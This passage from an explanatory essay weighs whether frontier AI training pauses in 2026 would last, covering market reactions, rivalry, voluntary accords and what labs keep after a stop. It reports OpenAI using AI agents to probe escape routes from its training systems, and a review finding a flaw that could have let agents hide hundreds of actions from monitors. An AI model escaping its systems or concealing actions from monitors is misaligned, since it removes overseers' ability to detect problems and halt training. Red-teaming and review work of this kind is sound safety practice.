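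Money may be less of an obstacle to pausing than it seems. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to UA.News, although a broker also recommended them that day and they joined a major share index. The journalist Reed Albergotti, cited by UA.News, argues that slowing down suits the companies because each stronger model costs far more than the last.

### Reasons to expect the stops to be brief

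The known pauses in training lasted days or weeks, and competitors kept working. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped for six months could lose its lead, and the burst might happen elsewhere. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had dropped its unconditional pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

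Nothing yet obliges the others to stop. Six large technology companies, including both laboratories, signed a White House accord on AI safety in September, but Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that it relies on self-regulation and that President Trump called it "morally binding", not legally enforceable. Trump has also said that the United States will not be "putting on brakes". An agreement among rivals to slow down might break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. The head of Nvidia, which sells the chips, does not think the industry needs to slow down. However, the Democrats made large gains in the November elections and may push for stricter rules.

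AI can also shorten the pauses it causes. During the September halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training. It expects models to do most of its security work soon, so a burst that made accidents more likely would also supply more labour for preventing them.

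Quick repairs may be incomplete, however. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked the fixes. Unlike a control rod, which works whatever the uranium does, a pause triggered by a monitoring alert depends on the model being unable to avoid the monitors.

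### Restarting after a stop

Disassembly and a pause differ most in what remains afterwards. Disassembly scatters a bomb's fuel, so the explosion cannot resume, whereas a laboratory that pauses keeps its chips, models and knowledge, and can restart at the level it had reached. In this respect a pause is more like the end of a TRIGA pulse, which leaves the core intact.

If AI research stopped completely for six weeks during the first year of the median software run, software would have doubled about 32 times by the end of that year instead of 35, and the missing doublings would arrive about six weeks late. Conditions for growth might even improve during the stop. If chips already on order kept the company's stock growing 2.5-fold a year, it would have about 11% more computing power when research resumed.

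A pause would therefore keep a burst small only if people kept renewing it, or if it led to changes that outlasted it. Destroying the chips or deleting the models would come closest to disassembly, but Amodei's proposed law would leave both in place and restrict how companies use them. Some of the changes made in 2026 could still have lasting effects. OpenAI says it will keep its most advanced models off the internet during training until it has adequate safeguards. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to safety work. If they stay there, the company will have fewer people improving its models after pretraining begins, for as long as that work still needs people.
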